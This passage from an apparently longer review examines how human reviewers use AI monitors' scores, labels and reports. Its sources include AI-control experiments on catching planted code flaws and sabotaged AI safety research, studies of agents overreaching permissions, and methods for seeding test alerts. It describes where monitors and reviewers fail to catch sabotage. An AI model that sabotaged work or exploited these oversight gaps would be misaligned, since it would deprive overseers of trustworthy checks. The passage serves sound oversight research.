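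The final display linked this checklist to the relevant passages and screenshots. The researchers compared it with the ordinary record of steps, and each participant judged four answers with each version. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the ordinary record. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record.

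Worryingly, average confidence among participants who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though this estimate comes from few judgements. A plausible explanation is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Each tick is a short verdict, and several in a row can make a bad answer look well checked. A monitor that fills in such a checklist from the agent's explanation could have the same problem.

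*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions if they can see which part of an answer is uncertain. The 192 online participants saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Everyone could open links and search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

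None of the cues improved accuracy. People got 65.7% of the questions right without cues, 61.7% with the single score, 64.6% with the scores on each step and 64.8% with the highlighted words. These differences were too small to show that the cues reduced accuracy.

People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no cue. Scores on each step did not increase agreement, but people who saw them checked less. They opened a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, as were people who saw the single score.

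Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display seemed informative enough to replace outside checks. Skipping those checks would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but language models are often confident even when they are wrong. The researchers also calculated and drew each type of cue differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the level of detail. If a monitor shows a diagram with a score on every command, reviewers may keep looking at the scores when they should be reading the commands.

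### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

An operator can also change when the reviewer sees the monitor's opinion. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products using an AI summary and customer reviews. The AI summary influenced their ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after. The influence of the customer reviews did not depend on their position. A monitor's verdict might likewise influence reviewers more if they read it before the transcript than after.

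Reviewers can still be influenced by the monitor after making their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. A 10-point difference in an expert's first estimate was associated with a difference of about 5.5 points in the final one, compared with about 4.4 points for a 10-point difference in the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced experts whether it would have improved or worsened their own, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. The operator therefore has to save the reviewer's first judgement, because the second is no longer independent of the monitor.

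*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta uses this order in a system for checking AI agents that answer businesses' customers. A person and an AI judge first label each sampled conversation without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that label stands. Otherwise, a more experienced reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision.

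The table gives the share of conversations in which each method correctly labelled whether the agent had completed the customer's task.

| | AI judge alone | Person alone | Combined process |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

These figures do not isolate the value of judging first, because the process also gives disputed cases to stronger reviewers, which could improve accuracy even if the first person had seen the AI's label. Luo and Gao had no comparison group and give no confidence intervals. If the person and the judge make the same mistake, nobody checks the conversation again unless it is in a later audit sample.

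Independent labels are more clearly useful for measuring how good a monitor is. Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year when an audit first compared it with independent labels of live conversations. For failures that were the agent's own fault, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was −0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The combined process had looked acceptable because the people working alongside the judge had been making up for its weakness.

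Labels from reviewers who have already seen the monitor's findings could hide such a problem. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied people who check AI-generated video ads for mistakes. Reviewers accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the flags. The ads probably contained more mistakes than that set, which may explain some of the gap. But if an operator calibrated a monitor only on accepted findings, any over-reliance by reviewers would make the monitor look better than it is.

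In the same study, hiding the findings also had disadvantages. On 60 ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for two reviewers who didn't see them. One of those two had marked 57% of scenes when reviewing the same ads with the findings two weeks earlier, but marked only 19% without them. That reviewer's attention also seemed to fade without the findings. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no such decline when the reviewer had the findings.

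Nobody had established which scenes were wrong, so the extra marks could be real mistakes people would otherwise have missed, false alarms they had accepted, or both. Still, reviewers who search for rare problems without guidance may well become bored and careless, and their independent judgement is of little use if they have barely looked.

Reviewing each item twice, once without the findings and once with them, also takes longer. The median review of an ad took 2.9 minutes without the findings and 4.1 minutes with them, so doing both would take up to 7 minutes, about 70% longer than a single review with the findings. If transcripts took as long as these ads, reviewing the 62 "high" flags in the earlier example twice would take about 7.2 hours instead of 4.2. Reviewing only a random tenth of the flags twice would add about 18 minutes.

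If the review queue contains only flagged sessions, hiding their scores does not make the review blind, because the reviewer still knows that the monitor found each one suspicious. Meta avoids this by sampling conversations whether or not the judge flagged them. A monitoring team could do the same by adding the unflagged sessions it checks at random to the same queue.

For the other flags, an operator could show the quoted passages first and hold back the verdict and score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The choice of passages would still reveal what the monitor suspected, but the reviewer would not have to search the whole transcript or start from the monitor's conclusion. If an agent is still running and may be uploading data, even this extra step could take too long. In that case, the reviewer can pause the agent based on the full report, and a colleague who has not seen the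 verdict can judge the case afterwards.

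## Experiments with people reviewing flagged cases

Few experiments have tested people on work that resembles reviewing an AI monitor's flags. The closest ones involved exam proctors doing their normal work, people given 90 seconds to judge a piece of code, and auditors given 90 minutes to judge a research project.

### False alerts in a proctor's queue

Duolingo, a language-learning company, runs an English test that people take at home. A model analyses each person's typing rhythm and raises an alert if the rhythm suggests "copy-typing", which means copying text instead of composing it. After the test, a trained proctor checks the recording and accepts or rejects the alert.

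In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested how proctors respond to false alerts. They attached false alerts to 170 finished sessions in which the model had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They then mixed these sessions into the proctors' queue without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not affect anyone's result.

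Proctors rejected only 50% of the false alerts. They presumably took ordinary behaviour, such as looking away from the screen, as confirmation of the rest.

Duolingo's guidelines had listed irregular typing among the signs to look for in the recording. Because the alert was already based on typing, a proctor could easily count the same evidence twice. Duolingo then replaced this sign with the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour. In a second round with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts.

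The new guidelines may not have caused all of the improvement. The two rounds were five months apart, the test had changed in the meantime, and nobody randomly assigned proctors to the old or new guidelines.

Under the new guidelines, proctors also rejected more of the model's own alerts, 13% compared with 9% under the old ones. Belzak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating, but note that they can't tell which of the rejected alerts were correct. The additional rejections could all have been of false alerts. Suppose 18% of the model's own alerts were false, and proctors rejected these as often as the planted ones but never rejected a correct alert. They would then have rejected 0.18 × 50% = 9% of the model's alerts under the old guidelines and 0.18 × 71% = 13% under the new ones, which matches the observed rates. But the increase could also include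 cheating that proctors let through.

Rejection rates varied widely with the test taker's nationality. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of false alerts about American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those about Indians and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second round, the rates were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so these figures are rough. An operator of an AI monitor could run the same check to see whether reviewers believe false alerts more readily about some teams, users or kinds of task.

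### Ninety seconds with or without a monitor's report

The Duolingo proctors always saw an alert, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one. A small pilot in 2025 made this comparison as part of research on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. One common proposal is to have a weaker but trusted model score all output and send the most suspicious to people.

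Eleven people each reviewed 20 code samples, with 90 seconds per sample to decide whether it contained a planted flaw. They knew that about half did. For a random selection of samples, they also saw a report from the monitor, GPT-4o mini, with a suspicion score and written comments. The organisers paid everyone and offered a prize for the highest accuracy.

Median accuracy was about 60%, and the report did not improve it. The monitor alone would have been right on 69% of samples at its best threshold. This comparison favours the monitor, since finding the best threshold requires knowing the answers, but the monitor was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.64.

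The time limit probably explains much of this. One of the most accurate participants got every sample right when the report was available, but admitted not reading most of the programming problems. The participant looked for a few surface signs, read the monitor's summary if there was one, and otherwise assumed the code was fine. General software engineering experience did not help much, but some familiarity with the programming language did.

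The report may have helped with difficult cases. On the ten flaws the organiser considered hardest to spot, median accuracy was about 16% without the report and 36% with it. The margins of error were wide, and all ten samples were flawed, so anything that made people more suspicious would have raised accuracy on them. Someone who called every sample flawed would have scored 100% on these ten and about 50% overall. With only about 110 judgements in each condition, the pilot could also have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in overall accuracy.

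In one of the difficult samples, the monitor's comments identified the right part of the code as "potentially non-trivial", but its score was only 1.5 out of 9. The comments also said that the code did not seem to hide anything malicious. A reviewer who saw only the score would have had good reason to dismiss the sample, and with almost any useful threshold, no reviewer would have seen it.

The monitor may have been judging whether someone had acted maliciously, when the question was whether the code gave wrong results. Separate scores for the two questions could have exposed the difference. The organiser also suggested having the monitor highlight the strangest passages in each sample, and sending people the cases that confuse the monitor most instead of those with the highest scores. This sample was chosen as an interesting example, so it doesn't show how often good comments come with a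 misleading score.

### Ninety minutes with two AI audits

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers 60 times as long. The study, led by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the records of 22 research projects. In 12, the researcher had deliberately distorted the main conclusion, and the other 10 were honest attempts. Twenty-five reviewers with varying experience completed 104 audits, each covering one project.

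The auditors saw the research question, the final report, the code and results, and a log of file changes and commands. In most cases they also received two audits written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. They could ask other AI agents for help, rerun the code and carry out new experiments, with no limit on computing costs. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes of active work, they estimated the probability of sabotage and made five guesses about what was wrong.

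After 90 minutes, the auditors' median stated probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The table shows the share of audits in which the stated probability reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Audits of sabotaged projects | Audits of honest projects |
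|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 82% | 73% |
| 54% | 51% | 31% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 54% to 30% catches many more sabotaged projects but more than doubles the false alarms. Raising it to 70% does not reliably separate sabotaged projects from honest ones, because auditors were almost as likely to be that suspicious of honest projects. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects flagged at a 50% threshold would be sabotaged.

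The auditors' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Shenoy and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for sabotage, 0 for honest work). The auditors scored 0.264, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. A team that collects probabilities from its reviewers therefore needs to check them against outcomes, as it would a monitor's scores.

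Identifying the flaws was even harder. Most sabotaged projects contained several planted flaws, so the auditors had 155 chances to identify one. They fully identified 27, partly identified 14 and missed the other 114. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether a guess was right, with a median of 30% for guesses that matched a planted flaw and 20% for those that did not.

All three auditors of one project put the probability of sabotage below 50%, including one who correctly identified the main flaw. An auditor can find a serious mistake and reasonably think it was an honest one. If the team recorded only the probability, it would lose the finding, even though the research needed correcting whether or not the flaw was deliberate. Similarly, the monitor's comments on the code sample in the pilot were more useful than its score.

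### How much the AI audits helped

The human auditors seem not to have used all the useful information in the AI audits they were given. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit for identifying a flaw and half credit for a partial diagnosis. For the flaws that mattered most to a project's conclusion, the two AI audits together earned 38% of the possible credit, compared with 25% for the average human audit. The AI audits fully identified one flaw that no person identified even partly.

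Ignoring the AI's suggestions was often sensible, though it looks like under-reliance. Across all nine models in the study, only about 18% of suggested problems matched a planted flaw, so the AI's diagnoses were useful only if the auditors could pick the correct ones out of a longer list of wrong ones. In comments on 93 audits, people mentioned the supplied AI audits or flags as useful in 21. They did so about equally often whether their final probability was accurate or not.

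Newer models working alone separated the projects better than people did, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra, even though neither could run experiments. The difference from people is uncertain because there were so few projects. It was larger on the six research questions that the team had not used to develop the models' instructions, where the AUROC was 0.79 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.75 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.51 for people.

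More time helped individual auditors only a little. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, and this increase may be due to chance. Some also dropped correct findings. Of the 22 flaws that auditors fully identified after 30 minutes, only 13 were still fully identified in their final reports. Saving early notes would preserve such findings.

Splitting the time among several people looked more promising. Three separate 30-minute audits together earned 39% of the credit for major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. That comparison assumes somebody can tell which of the three auditors' guesses are right, and the auditors were not working to a 30-minute limit. Still, if a review team has 90 minutes for an important case, adding a second independent reader may help more than giving the first one extra time.

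Auditors did no better on later projects than on earlier ones, even though they learned the truth after each project. Few people completed many audits, so a gradual improvement would have been hard to detect.

### Radiologists who see suspicion scores

Radiologists have used numerical suspicion scores for longer than reviewers of AI agents have. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in Sweden assessed mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas and scored each one from 0 to 100. The software also flagged any exam with an area that scored 40 or higher.

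With the software's scores, the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 7% lower, and their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 28% higher. The mean time for two radiologists to read an exam fell from 21 seconds to 13. In a monitoring queue, missing more cases in exchange for faster reviews and fewer false alarms could be a good tradeoff for minor misconduct but a bad one for severe misconduct.

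The study also shows why test results may not carry over to everyday work. Its cases included a much higher share of cancers than normal screening does. Without the software, its radiologists caught markedly more of the cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than radiologists had when they assessed the same women during routine screening. People who expect more problems seem to become more suspicious. Reviewers who know that about half of their cases are real, as in the code pilot and the research audits, may likewise flag far more than they would in a queue where real cases are rare.

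### Scores against labels

None of these experiments compared a score with a label, or either with a combined format. Duolingo changed the instructions but kept the same kind of alert. The code pilot always showed the score and the comments together. Shenoy and colleagues did not vary the format of the AI audits they supplied.

The closest comparison of labels and percentages used chatbot answers instead of records of AI activity. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Below the answer was either a "high" or "low" confidence label or a percentage, 85% or 30%. People trusted the answer slightly more with a label than with a percentage, by about 0.13 standard deviations. In separate interviews with eight people, most had said they preferred percentages.

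The stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so greater trust was no advantage in this experiment. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by a similarly small amount, so the stated confidence influenced people about as much as the answer's actual correctness did. The experiment did not include a combined format, and participants did not have to act on what they read.

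Hossain and colleagues tested people who were approving an AI agent's actions, but they varied the evidence and showed no score or verdict. Evidence reduced unsafe approvals and made people's confidence more accurate. The Brier score for their stated confidence fell from 0.210 with a bare prompt to 0.164 with a full log and 0.143 with a display organised around consequences. People rated the workload at about 44 and 43 out of 100 for the two fuller displays, compared with 27 for the bare prompt. A score or label could be valuable if it reduced this workload without reducing accuracy, but the experiment didn't test that.

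*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides another baseline for people working from ordinary prompts. Participants approved 96 of 238 prompts (40%) for actions in which the agent overreached. A second group wrote rules in advance that settled some requests automatically, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached a prompt. Overall, this group blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than the group with ordinary prompts, by 25 percentage points in the study's initial sample of 94 people.

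People who wrote rules were prompted only about the actions their rules left undecided, so their higher approval rate does not prove that writing rules made them careless. A monitoring team could make the same mistake with its own figures. If a new monitor handles the obvious cases automatically, reviewers' accuracy on the remaining cases may fall even though they are as careful as before.

*Making AI Severity Scores More Reliable in Radiology* proposes showing radiologists the same images twice, once with the AI's score alone and once with two error rates beside it. The rates are the share of positive findings at that score threshold that are wrong and the share of negative findings that miss a real problem. Both would come from the hospital's own past cases. A similar trial for AI monitors would test whether reviewers decide better when they see "about 1 in 5 are real" beside a score.

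### Using seeded alerts to compare formats

Without waiting for such a trial, an operator can use Duolingo's method to test any format on the people who will use it. The operator places cases with known answers in the normal queue, which is called seeding, and counts how often reviewers get them right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations seed failures among the actions awaiting approval and track how many failures their reviewers catch, how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the system.

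To compare formats, the operator would randomly assign each seeded case to show a score, a label or both, and keep the rest of the report the same. Random assignment within the same weeks would avoid the main weakness of Duolingo's comparison. The operator also needs to include real problems among the seeded cases, because otherwise a format that led reviewers to dismiss everything would look perfect.

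The number of seeded cases depends on how large a difference the operator wants to detect. The operator would need about 350 false alerts per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 60% to 70%. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, testing three formats would take 175 hours of reviewers' time. For a difference as large as Duolingo's, from 50% to 71%, about 80 alerts per format would be enough, or 40 hours in total. These figures treat every decision as independent, so somewhat more alerts would be needed when a few reviewers make all the decisions. Seeding real problems would add to the total, and confirmed ones may be scarce.

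False alerts used to test reviewers should resemble the monitor's real mistakes. Duolingo attached its false alerts to sessions that its model had rated very unlikely to involve copy-typing. Real false alarms come from sessions that the model rated as suspicious, so they may be harder to reject. The operator of an AI monitor can instead show reviewers past false alarms that they have not seen. If most flags are false, the operator should have plenty of these. They also come with the monitor's real reasons and quotations, which the operator needs for testing reports that include evidence.

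The result may depend on the reviewers' experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made only 30 such assessments per condition, but a format that works for experienced reviewers might still fail with new ones.

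Experienced reviewers can still be misled by wrong suggestions, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An operator who tests a format in its first week, before reviewers trust it, could therefore underestimate how often they will follow its mistakes.

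Seeding also changes the queue it is meant to measure. In the earlier example, 12 of the 62 "high" flags were real, or 19%. Adding 6 false alerts would lower the share to 18%, which reviewers would hardly notice, but adding 60 would lower it to 10%, and reviewers might learn to ignore the label. The operator also has to intercept decisions on seeded cases before they take effect, for example by suspending someone's access. This is easy with finished sessions. With a running agent, a false alert could interrupt useful work, so it is safer to stage the case in a test environment.
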